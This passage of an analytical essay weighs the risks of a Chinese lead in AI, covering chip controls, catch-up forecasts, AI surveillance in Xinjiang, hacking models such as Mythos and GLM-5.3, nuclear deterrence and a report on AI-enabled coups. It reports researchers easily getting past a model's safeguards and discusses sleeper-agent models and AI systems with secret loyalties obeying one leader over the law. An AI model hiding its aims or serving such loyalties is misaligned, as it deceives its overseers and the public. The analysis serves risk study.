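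Anthropic thinks domestic production is unlikely to do this soon. Chinese chipmakers lack extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technology for printing the finest circuits, and can't make high-bandwidth memory at scale. Beijing began investing heavily in chips before the export controls, but Chinese labs still complain of shortages. An executive at one Chinese cloud company said the effect of supplying restricted American chips would be "huge, really huge".

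This is decent evidence about the next two or three years, but weaker evidence about the 2030s. By then China may have solved some of these problems, with AI helping to design the chips. The controls could even speed this up by guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers a market. Anthropic sees little evidence that China's push for self-sufficiency will threaten the American lead, but that push was always going to take many years, so the lack of results so far is only weak evidence that it will fail.

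A crisis in the chip supply chain is less likely to help China. Stewart reports research showing that China is more exposed to such disruptions than the United States.

Anthropic also says that Chinese labs lack the revenue and capital to pay for the compute they would need to catch up. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise says the long-run future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, since only real revenue brings in more investment.

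Lower prices may help them earn it. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost of an average task on its Intelligence Index at $0.94 for Kimi K3 and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. But a model with a lower price per word can still cost more per task if it needs many more words to finish. Kimi K3 cost more than Opus 4.8 on the test of office work, where it spent nearly an hour on each task.

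### Ahead in what?

China is already ahead of the United States in open-weight models. On Raschka's measure, the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier in December, nearly three months further back than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A foreign government or company that wants to run a model on its own machines therefore has good reason to choose a Chinese one.

Anthropic divides the competition into four contests: who builds the best models, who puts them to use at home, whose AI the rest of the world uses, and which countries stay politically stable as their economies change. It considers the first the most important, and it avoids describing the competition as a race with a finish line.

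Beijing is pushing hard for AI adoption at home. Its "AI+" programme promotes AI across the economy and the state, and gives high priority to "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines. A country that manufactures a lot could gain a great deal from a model good enough to run a factory, even if a US company has a better one. In Anthropic's bad scenario, Huawei and Alibaba also run datacenters around the world, especially in poorer countries, and offer cheap models that are slightly out of date.

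These contests affect the risk of rival dominance very differently. Selling cheap AI to much of the world would give Beijing influence over those markets, but it would still be far from able to force well-armed countries to give in. Faster adoption of AI by the Chinese army is more worrying.

Anthropic's claims about adoption are hard to reconcile. It says a government can field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". If so, both armies will adopt new models quickly, and the slower one will have little time to lose the advantage of better models. If adoption takes years, as Ding's work on electricity suggests, China could gain a lot by adopting faster, but a model lead of a few months would matter much less. Fast military adoption and a large gain from adopting faster could both be possible if armies adopt AI quickly and economies adopt it slowly, but Anthropic doesn't make that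 argument.

### Projections of when China catches up

The most specific forecasts extend past trends, and their results depend heavily on which index they use. In July 2026, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would pass American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with Moonshot passing Anthropic as early as February 2027. But scaling01 also projected that Chinese models would never catch up on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

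Mozilla's figures show the length of task that open-weight models can handle doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can currently handle tasks about 1.74 times as long, so open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months if both rates held.

There is good reason to distrust this kind of calculation. In June 2026 Dborin, in *Prediction*, extended the trend on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and projected that the gap between open-weight and closed models would disappear on 3 December 2026. On that date, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on the Progress Index. It was still 11 to 12 points short of the top closed models on the Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

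Forecasts of a lasting American lead can also be too confident. scaling01 used the Epoch index to estimate that Chinese models would need about 11 months to match Mythos Preview, with a 90% range of roughly nine to 14 months. Within seven months of Mythos Preview's launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5, a model about as strong as Mythos Preview, on the Progress Index. This suggests that the estimate was too long but doesn't refute it, because the two indexes differ.

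Turning any of these projections into a probability that China will lead takes some guesswork. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the Intelligence Index trend is the right guide, a 50% chance that, if so, it continues until China passes America, and no chance of a Chinese lead otherwise. That gives a 15% chance that China gets ahead. If China then has a 50% chance of going from a lead to coercing others, and a 50% chance of going from there to lasting dominance, the chance of lasting dominance by this route is just under 4%. Someone who thinks a lead would almost certainly bring lasting dominance would put the chance at nearly 15%.

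## Xinjiang and the harm of AI in authoritarian hands

The risk from a Chinese lead in AI depends on both how likely it is and how much harm it would do. As evidence of the harm, Anthropic points to Xinjiang, a region of north-western China that is home to 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Anthropic says that facial recognition, biometric data and the monitoring of communications enabled "repression at a scale that humans alone could not achieve" there. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites credible estimates that the government was holding up to a million people in "political education" camps. Xinjiang leaves little doubt about how cruelly the Chinese Communist Party can treat people under its control, but it is less clear how much of the repression depended on AI, or whether it would get worse if China had the world's best models.

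### From a data point to a detention

In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained an app that officials used to communicate with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), the system that combined much of Xinjiang's surveillance data. Cure53, a Berlin security company, helped reverse engineer the app. The researchers never logged in, so they learned a lot about the instructions officials received through the app but much less about the central system.

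Cameras, some with facial recognition, filmed the streets, and "wifi sniffers" recorded the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints, gated housing estates and schools supplied records of who passed through. Officials gathered the rest of the data by visiting homes and typing in details such as the colour of a family's car and each person's height to the centimetre.

The platform attached all this to each person's national identity number and looked for departures from what the authorities considered normal. It could flag someone for using a phone registered to another person, using more electricity than usual, or leaving their home area without police permission. Officials also treated 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. Even being related to someone with a new phone number could prompt an investigation. Many of the triggers had no clear connection to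 terrorism, the official reason for the surveillance.

When the platform flagged someone, it sent an official instructions through the app to investigate and report back. It also produced lists of people for officials to consider detaining and sent warnings to checkpoints. The authorities sent some people to prisons or camps, put others under house arrest, and barred others from leaving their area or the country. According to Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020), the platform apparently flagged the more than 2,000 people on a leaked list of detainees from Aksu prefecture, and officials then evaluated them and sent them to camps.

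So the software flagged people for investigation using criteria that humans had set, and humans decided whom to detain. Much of the software seems to have been simple. For example, if a car's driver was not its registered owner, the platform flagged the driver. South China Morning Post's *China's big data policing platform 'arbitrarily' targets Uygurs in Xinjiang* reported that Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch called predictive policing a "pseudoscientific fig leaf" for repression.

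The human decision was a poor safeguard, though. *The party's AI*, a study by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that early versions of the platform wrongly classified some people as high-risk, and that police had orders to follow it without question. Official documents also said that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken". The software widened the search, but being flagged was so dangerous mainly because the party had already decided on mass detention.

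### Does facial recognition prevent unrest?

Xinjiang can't show how much AI adds to political control, because the government introduced the technology, the camps and a huge police presence at around the same time. The best attempt to isolate the effect of AI, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), covers all of China. It combines 9,267 reports of unrest from 2014 to 2020 with nearly three million government contracts, including 28,023 public security contracts with facial recognition companies.

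They first found that a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below a province) led its police to buy about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter.

It is hard to measure whether the technology works because the places that buy the most of it also have the most unrest. The researchers therefore used an algorithm to find the local weather conditions that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. They then checked whether such weather produced less unrest in places where the police already had more facial recognition.

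It did. With both quantities in standard deviations, and the police's stock of AI measured from its average, the estimate was roughly

effect of weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × stock of police AI

In a prefecture with an average stock of AI, a one-unit worsening of the weather raised unrest by 0.92. Where the stock was one standard deviation higher, it raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. Adding cameras to the AI cut the weather's effect by at least half, while cameras alone had no effect. Facial recognition bought by public bodies other than the security agencies, such as hospitals and schools, had no detectable effect either, so better governance in places with more AI is less likely to explain the results.

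The estimate is imprecise. The 95% range for the main result, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about zero to a reduction of nearly half. The researchers didn't randomly assign AI to prefectures, so something else about the places that bought more of it could explain part of the result. The study also measures how strongly unrest responds to shocks, not whether the regime would fall without AI. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China owes its political stability primarily to AI.

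The study's other main finding is that companies that won a police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6%. Some of the growth was in commercial software, and the companies became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression can therefore help a country compete for the lead in AI by paying for innovation, at least in facial recognition. It is unclear whether it helps much with frontier language models, because they depend far more on compute and the study's data end before the current boom.

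### Language models in the police station and the courtroom

The Chinese state now uses language models at almost every stage of criminal justice. Ryan and colleagues found that a county police force in Gansu was analysing the movements of suspects and vehicles with a platform that incorporates DeepSeek. The prison authority in Fujian said it was using DeepSeek to build profiles of prisoners from their communications, family background and risk assessments. By October 2024 the company iFlyTek had deployed its model in 89 judicial bodies, including 28 courts.

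Shanghai's prosecutors have gone further than most in using AI. Their system reviews evidence and recommends sentences. Officially the human still decides, but a prosecutor who wants to drop a case after the system recommends prosecution must explain why and fill in a form for a superior's approval, so leniency takes more work than following the recommendation.

Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, and the conviction rate was 99.7%, so AI has little room to raise that rate. AI could do more harm by lengthening sentences or making it easier to prosecute more people. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the threats AI poses in the Chinese judiciary differ from the old ones in degree rather than type.

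AI already does much of the censoring in China. Tencent and Baidu sell systems that scan text, images and video and can block a post before anyone sees it. Chinese law makes platforms responsible for what their users write, so smaller companies have good reason to buy these tools. Fergus Ryan, the study's lead author, has since warned about a more active form of control, in IPS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026).

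DeepSeek and most other commercial models are weak in Uyghur and Tibetan because so few customers speak these languages. Uyghurs and Tibetans are among the people the party watches most closely, and the state is funding work to close this gap, including at a Beijing laboratory that is developing models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. The laboratory lists monitoring public opinion among its research priorities.

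### Does AI free rulers from human enforcers?

Like Amodei and Forethought, Anthropic predicts in *2028* that powerful AI may free rulers from their dependence on human enforcers.

AI reduces the labour needed to watch people. *Tyranny of City Brain* (2024) points out that someone has to monitor the 20 million cameras in China's national network. If one person could watch 20 screens, round-the-clock monitoring would take a million people per shift. Software that searches the footage removes most of that work.

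AI appears to save labour elsewhere too. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. *O estado de vigilância impulsionado por IA da China* (2026), the Portuguese edition of a *Journal of Democracy* article, reports that language models are taking over the coordination of police units from command centres. In Anhui province, an AI system reportedly cut the time prosecutors needed to review certain cases by 50% to 70%, so the same staff could review two to three times as many such cases.

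But the surveillance in Xinjiang needed an enormous staff. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor residents. If these officials all served at once, there was one for every 65 Turkic Muslims in the region. The platform created a lot of this work, because somebody had to follow up each flag. One official complained that colleagues had worked so hard to keep up that their eyes were red. Human Rights Watch doubted that the authorities could sustain this effort indefinitely, but noted that they might automate more of the data collection.

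Censorship also still needs human reviewers. Ryan and colleagues examined 100 job advertisements from 2025 for content reviewers. Employers wanted "political acumen" and sometimes knowledge of Uyghur or Tibetan, and usually offered 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). Reviewers catch satire and coded references that the software misses, and their corrections help to train it. Ryan and colleagues expect future systems to need fewer reviewers.

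Staff counts capture only part of the change, however, because a ruler depends on enforcers' obedience as well as their numbers. The Xinjiang app scored officials' performance and let superiors track their work, and in the wider campaign the authorities detained officials they considered disloyal. Shanghai's system reports prosecutors who depart from its recommendations. Tools like these could make it harder for enforcers to quietly refuse orders long before they make those enforcers unnecessary.

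The evidence supports a weaker claim than Anthropic's. AI makes surveillance cheaper and probably makes officials easier to control, but China still relies on people to question suspects, make arrests and guard prisoners. Anthropic's prediction is about much more powerful systems, so this evidence doesn't rule it out. But Xinjiang is an example of a state using AI to direct a large workforce, and a state that hardly needs one is still a forecast.

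The evidence on whether AI makes the regime more durable is even weaker. The party has ruled since 1949, mostly without AI, and survived the protests of 1989 by killing demonstrators. The weather study suggests that facial recognition helps it contain local unrest. But we can't infer from it what would happen in a national crisis, when the army's loyalty would probably matter more than the police's ability to recognise faces.

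### What China sells abroad

People in other countries could suffer if their governments buy the same tools. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021, mostly by searching company websites and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

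The researchers compared these deals with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics, and found that China's advantage was greater in surveillance AI. Its surveillance AI sales also went disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, especially in years when those countries had political unrest. American sales showed no such pattern. An earlier version on the Brookings website, *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI*, also reported that countries with little AI investment of their own were especially likely to buy from China.

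However, autocracies and weak democracies in the data made roughly three-quarters of their deals with companies from countries other than China. On average, each made 8.5 deals, of which 2.2 were with China. The average strong democracy made 18.2 deals, but only 1.6 were with China.

Anthropic says that Chinese exports have helped foreign autocrats stifle dissent and entrench themselves. The study finds only that political institutions got worse around the time that autocracies and weak democracies imported Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. The imports may not have caused the decline, since a frightened government might buy cameras and weaken the courts in the same year. In mature democracies, the study finds no decline in the quality of elections alongside such imports.

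The data have other weaknesses. They count deals, so a single camera project can weigh as much as a system for a whole city, and a sale doesn't prove that the buyer used the product against dissidents. American companies may also keep quiet about sales to dictators. That is a less serious problem for Beraja and colleagues' main conclusions, because they got similar results when they left American exports out of the comparison.

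### How much of the harm needs a Chinese lead?

For people in China, most of the harm described here does not depend on China having the best models. The Xinjiang platform ran largely on simple rules in 2017, and police and prisons now use DeepSeek even though it trails the best American models. In September 2025 China Mobile's Tibet branch sought a contractor to move a Tibetan language model onto Huawei chips, so at least some of this work can run on Chinese hardware.

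Better models would still make matters worse. The authorities could use them to interpret coded speech and minority languages, and might use them to combine scattered records into a convincing case against somebody. But keeping China a year behind would mostly delay these abilities by a year. A shortage of chips might protect people more than a lag in model quality, because continuously analysing what 1.4 billion people say takes a lot of compute even with a mediocre model.

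A Chinese lead in AI would matter somewhat more in countries that buy Chinese technology. Better products could win China more customers, and its companies might sell to governments that other suppliers refuse. But price and willingness to sell probably matter as much as quality, and a dictator who can't get the best Chinese system can often buy an adequate one elsewhere.

Who leads in AI matters most to people in democracies, because the main danger to them is that China uses superior AI to coerce their governments. China can already reach some of them without leading in AI. Human Rights Watch reported that Chinese authorities pressed Turkic Muslims abroad for their addresses and workplaces. The Beijing laboratory collects online material from countries along China's Belt and Road trade routes. But imposing anything like the repression in Xinjiang on another country would take far more than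 surveillance software, because China already had police, courts and prisons in Xinjiang before it built the platform.

This weakens the case for supplying the American government. In the earlier invented example with equal harms, supply removed 3 points of expected harm and added 2. If 30 of the 100 points for rival dominance represent repression inside China that would happen anyway, supply removes only 2.1 points, barely more than it adds. If the figure is 40 points, supply removes only 1.8 and the developer should refuse.

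## Claude Mythos and how much power an AI lead gives

The danger of a Chinese lead in AI depends on how much power a lead gives. Amodei's June 2026 comparison of Marines and medieval swordsmen implies that a three-year lead would be overwhelming. He imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, which could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and so on.

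For a lead to become a decisive strategic advantage, roughly five things have to happen:

1. A country gets clearly better models than its rivals.
2. The models help it develop weapons and hacking tools much faster.
3. Its armed forces deploy the results at scale before others catch up.
4. The new weapons defeat nuclear deterrence, so nobody can credibly threaten to retaliate.
5. The lead lasts or grows, because AI builds better AI.

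If each step is 90% likely given the steps before it, the whole chain is 59% likely. At 70% per step, it is 17% likely. Very fast self-improvement would make all the other steps more likely, so people who disagree about the chain often disagree mainly about how likely such self-improvement is.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at hacking, is the best test so far of the early steps. Amodei thinks it proved beyond doubt that AI models now matter strategically to nations.

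### What Mythos could do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Its researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, call it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software, for example to take over the computer running it.)

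Anthropic considered Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release. It gave access to selected organisations, including Mozilla, Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud business, so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic called this programme Project Glasswing and offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits. They found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

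The most careful outside assessment, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. It combines about 15 benchmarks into a single index of exploitation skill. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of three to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

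So Mythos Preview's lead over its closest American competitor was probably closer to four months than seven. Some people thought it had no lead at all. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside testing suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version of GPT-5.5, was just as good at finding bugs and writing exploits. Epoch AI explains that some early comparisons with GPT-5.5 used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and that both models scored close to the maximum on several of the tests.

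It is much less clear whether Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities on record at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a huge amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious, both of which save human experts time.

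Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested the model. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the clearest improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. In three of ten attempts, Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations, "Cooling Tower", which no other model had completed.

### How soon Chinese models came close

In June 2026, the best open-weight model at hacking was GLM-5.2, made by Zhipu (Z.ai). CAISI rated it similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, an American model from February. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI warned that these figures did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview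 had just made.

In July, joint tests by the British and American institutes suggested that Chinese labs might struggle to match the best American models at hacking. The institutes tested Moonshot's new Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 never achieved full control, meaning the ability to run any code, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5.

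A month later, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report Zhipu's results for it and for Mythos 5, the slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the American average from the July tests.

| Model | Date | ExploitBench score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 24% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 32% | UK AISI / CAISI |
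| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 54.4% | Baptista and Chen |
| Leading American models, average | July 2026 | 76.2% | The Decoder |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 78.0% | Baptista and Chen |

Zhipu's score more than doubled in two months but remained well below Mythos 5's. In a separate timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours, while Mythos 5 completed 181. Over the next four hours, GLM-5.3 completed 25 more and Mythos 5 completed 66 more. If the models finished the easier tasks first, Mythos 5's advantage was proportionally larger on the harder ones.

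Zhipu delayed releasing the model's parameters by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay doesn't seem to have helped much, since Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. They wrote on 29 September that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

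The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

GLM-5.3 was still good enough to be dangerous. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave it security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes, then built attacks that compromised six recent versions of the browser, using about $1,000 of compute. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

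Moonshot followed on 23 October with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the results were:

- 90.5% for a version trained without those cuts
- 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, a model from DeepSeek
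- 81% for Kimi K3.1 Pro as released
- 33.3% for Kimi K3

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but it still did far better than Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so Moonshot achieved this improvement in about three months without building a new base model. The Chinese government could presumably ask for the version without the cuts, so the released model's score is a poor guide to what the state can use.

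These scores are not comparable with the ones on ExploitBench. Moonshot's test counts solved tasks, while ExploitBench gives partial credit for each of 16 abilities that an attacker can gain on the way to full control. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without getting full control once. So although its score on Moonshot's test was similar (33.3%), Kimi K3.1 Pro's 81% on that test doesn't show that it is ahead of Mythos 5. Moonshot says Kimi K3.1 Pro is still behind the best closed models.

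A Chinese company announced a model with the same kind of ability about four months after Mythos Preview, and by late October at least three Chinese companies had strong hacking models. None of these results shows that China had matched the best American model.

### From hacking to coercion

It is unclear whether Mythos gave any government the power to coerce others. Epoch AI and the government institutes measured how well the models could hack. They give no example of a state using Mythos to force a concession from another, but this is weak evidence that no state did, because intelligence agencies keep such operations secret.

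The episode also probably understates what a state could do with this kind of lead, since Anthropic used its own mainly for defence. A government that had Mythos Preview to itself could have kept those 10,000 flaws secret and used them in attacks.

However, the tests make hacking look easier than it is. The simulated company network had no defenders, didn't penalize the attacker for setting off alarms, and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker to follow. Early users of Mythos Preview also found that they still needed skilled people to direct it and check its work. Hacking is also awkward to use as a threat, because a country that proves it can break into a power grid gives the victim a reason to look for the flaw and a clue about where it is.

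Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI and education, asks what a country would lead in, by how much and for how long. *The Race to What?* responds to a September essay in which Amodei warned that a Chinese lead could let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard agrees that democracies need to keep up with China. But drones also require minerals, factories, energy, trained units and transport to the battlefield, which a better model doesn't automatically supply.

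In Bauschard's example of what a real advantage might look like, China uses AI to attack American weapons and infrastructure, and American systems can neither detect the attacks nor recover from them. As far as the public evidence shows, Mythos gave nobody an advantage like that.

Amodei could reply that millions of AI geniuses would improve the factories and logistics too. That is plausible, but building the factories would take time, and a lead of a few months might end before they opened. The objection is also less reassuring about China than about other countries. China is the world's largest manufacturer, so it could probably turn good drone designs into large numbers of drones faster than the United States. Hacking needs no factories, so it is one of the areas where a short lead is most likely to matter.

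### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence works because a country that suffers a devastating attack can still destroy the attacker's cities. To escape this threat, the attacker has to stop nearly every warhead. If an opponent has 1,000 warheads and AI helps the attacker destroy or intercept 99% of them, ten still get through. The attacker would also have to be confident of success without ever having tried such an attack against a real opponent.

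Law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt that even radically advanced AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. Many Chinese nuclear systems, like many American and Russian ones, are not connected to networks and would be hard to disrupt by hacking. Mythos's skill at breaking into software is therefore little evidence that AI can defeat deterrence. An attacker might instead use AI to track submarines or shoot down missiles, but those tasks require different abilities. Arbel and Tokson accept, however, that a superintelligence might find methods that humans could neither imagine nor counter.

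Even the prospect of losing the deterrent could be dangerous. Arbel and Tokson warn that a country might strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons, if it expected its rival to neutralise its defences and thought waiting would be worse. Bauschard cites an FP Analytics report suggesting that China might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to AGI. If so, efforts to lengthen the American lead carry a risk of war, and that risk should count against supplying the government in any decision about whether to do so.

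But China could impose its will on many countries without defeating anyone's nuclear deterrent. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and they might doubt that an ally would risk its own cities to protect them from a cyberattack or a blockade. The nuclear argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that China could force the United States to surrender, but a much weaker reason to think that China's neighbours would be safe.

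### Can a lead feed on itself?

Mythos Preview beat the trend by seven months, which is about a fifth of a three-year lead. If leads always disappeared within months, it would matter little whether Amodei was right about the Marines and the swordsmen.

Arbel and Tokson think rivals will usually catch up, because knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that racing ahead can therefore speed up rivals. They also expect rivals to steal models and methods, which are easier to steal than nuclear secrets because they are kept in private companies' networked datacenters.

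Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technologies spread slowly. A few countries have kept their leads in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography for decades, because these depend on enormous investment and on manufacturing skills that nobody can learn from a paper. They think AI is different, but frontier AI runs on chips made with these lithography machines. The American lead in compute may therefore last much longer than any lead in algorithms.

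If AI starts to build better AI, a country could use its lead to extend it. Arbel and Tokson doubt this would last, because returns to research usually diminish and hardware and electricity would become bottlenecks. The lead in MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation widened because the growth rate kept rising. When growth is slower than exponential, a relative lead shrinks. For example, if capability grew with the square of time, a country one year ahead would be four times as capable as its rival in the rival's first year (2² against 1²), but only 1.21 times as capable in the rival's tenth (11² against 10²).

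The Mythos case doesn't show which of these is right, because a lead in hacking, unlike a lead in AI research, doesn't help much with building the next model. Anthropic also announced Mythos Preview and later sold a version of it to the public. A company or government with a model that could greatly speed up AI research might keep it secret. Rivals would then have no outputs to copy and might not know what they were trying to match.

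Faster progress would also make a short lead a bigger advantage. If Chinese companies stayed five months behind while AI progress became 7.2 times as fast as it is now, the gap would equal three years of progress at today's pace (5 × 7.2 = 36 months). China would still reach the same level five months later, as Arbel and Tokson would point out, so the lead's importance would depend on whether the leader could do something irreversible in that time. That seems unlikely if it had to build a missile shield, but less unlikely if an attack needed only software.

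### Who would use the advantage

Even if a lead let China dominate other countries, that would not prove it would try. Bauschard complains that Amodei goes from China being authoritarian and possibly ahead to China dominating democracies, with too little argument in between. Current Affairs' distinction between repression and aggression also applies here. Communist Albania was one of the most repressive states in Europe but invaded no other country, while democratic Britain and France ruled large colonial empires by force.

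The best reply is that a government's restraint may depend on how much it would lose through aggression. Beijing says it intends to take Taiwan, and overwhelming superiority would let it do so with far smaller losses. It could also adopt larger ambitions once it had the means to pursue them. But this worry reasonably applies to any state with a decisive advantage. China's record of repression is better evidence of how it would treat people it came to rule than of how likely it is to rule them.

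If the chain holds, an AI lead would also give an American president more power at home, as Katzke and Futerman warned. Gaining that power would take fewer steps. Courts, newspapers and opposition parties have no nuclear weapons, so an advantage far too small to defeat China might be enough to overpower them. People who trust nuclear deterrence to prevent Chinese domination therefore can't use the same argument to dismiss the danger from an American president.

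## The AI-enabled coups report and the risk from elected leaders

A president who wants to overpower the courts still needs people to carry out his orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how AI could change that in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Forethought published in April 2025. They focus on AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They judged the models of early 2025 too limited to help much with a coup, but noted that many researchers and company leaders thought far more capable AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

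### Three risk factors

The first risk factor is an AI workforce that is loyal only to whoever runs an institution. Leaders must earn and keep the loyalty of human staff, but developers could give AI systems any loyalties they choose. AI systems could end up loyal to a leader without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settles which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

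The second is secret loyalty, where a model could appear to serve the public while working for one person. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company is best placed to create secret loyalties on a large scale, because a compromised model could pass its loyalty on to the models it helps to build, and eventually to military systems. A president has less need for secrecy, since he can say openly that government AI ought to obey him.

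The third risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest models. Rising costs could leave very few companies at the frontier, and companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI also replaces most of the researchers, access to the most dangerous capabilities might shrink to a handful of executives and senior officials. They could then ask the models how to get loyal systems into the army, so exclusive access can lead to the first risk factor.

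### How a president might use them

Forethought imagines a popular president who orders AI systems to be deployed throughout the executive branch. The systems prioritize his directives and do only minimal checks on whether they are legal. Some officials resign in protest, and the courts, under pressure, let him go ahead.

Governments leave many of their legal powers unused for lack of staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could investigate every prominent opponent and prosecute the ones who had broken some minor rule. He could also use AI to replace staff in bodies meant to restrain him, such as an electoral commission. If taxes on AI companies paid for most of the government, he would have less reason to worry about strikes or about whether citizens prospered. Forethought compares this to oil states, whose rulers often answer less to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing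 them.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson said that a president with a loyal robot army in place of human soldiers would probably use as little force as possible, so that people would keep seeing his rule as legitimate. Drones would clear a protest and send everyone home. The president would ignore one court ruling, then another, until it became obvious that nobody could stop him.

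A president wouldn't need the whole army to stage a coup. According to Forethought, 150 soldiers overthrew a president of Gabon in the 1960s, and ten carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. Davidson explains this with an argument from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other, so they side with whoever they expect to win. A small group that seizes the radio station and announces victory can succeed even if most of the army dislikes it, as long as nobody contradicts the announcement. Davidson therefore thinks it would be enough for 10% of military AI systems to be loyal to the president if the other 90% did nothing.

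The same logic explains why the need for human cooperation is a useful check. If an illegal order needs 20 people to carry it out, and each has an independent 95% chance of complying, the chance that all 20 comply is only about 36%. In practice, soldiers influence each other and a plot can survive some refusals, but each extra person needed is another chance for it to fail. Twenty copies of one AI model with the same 95% chance of complying would probably all make the same decision, so the chance that all 20 comply would be close to 95%.

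### South Korea's six hours of martial law

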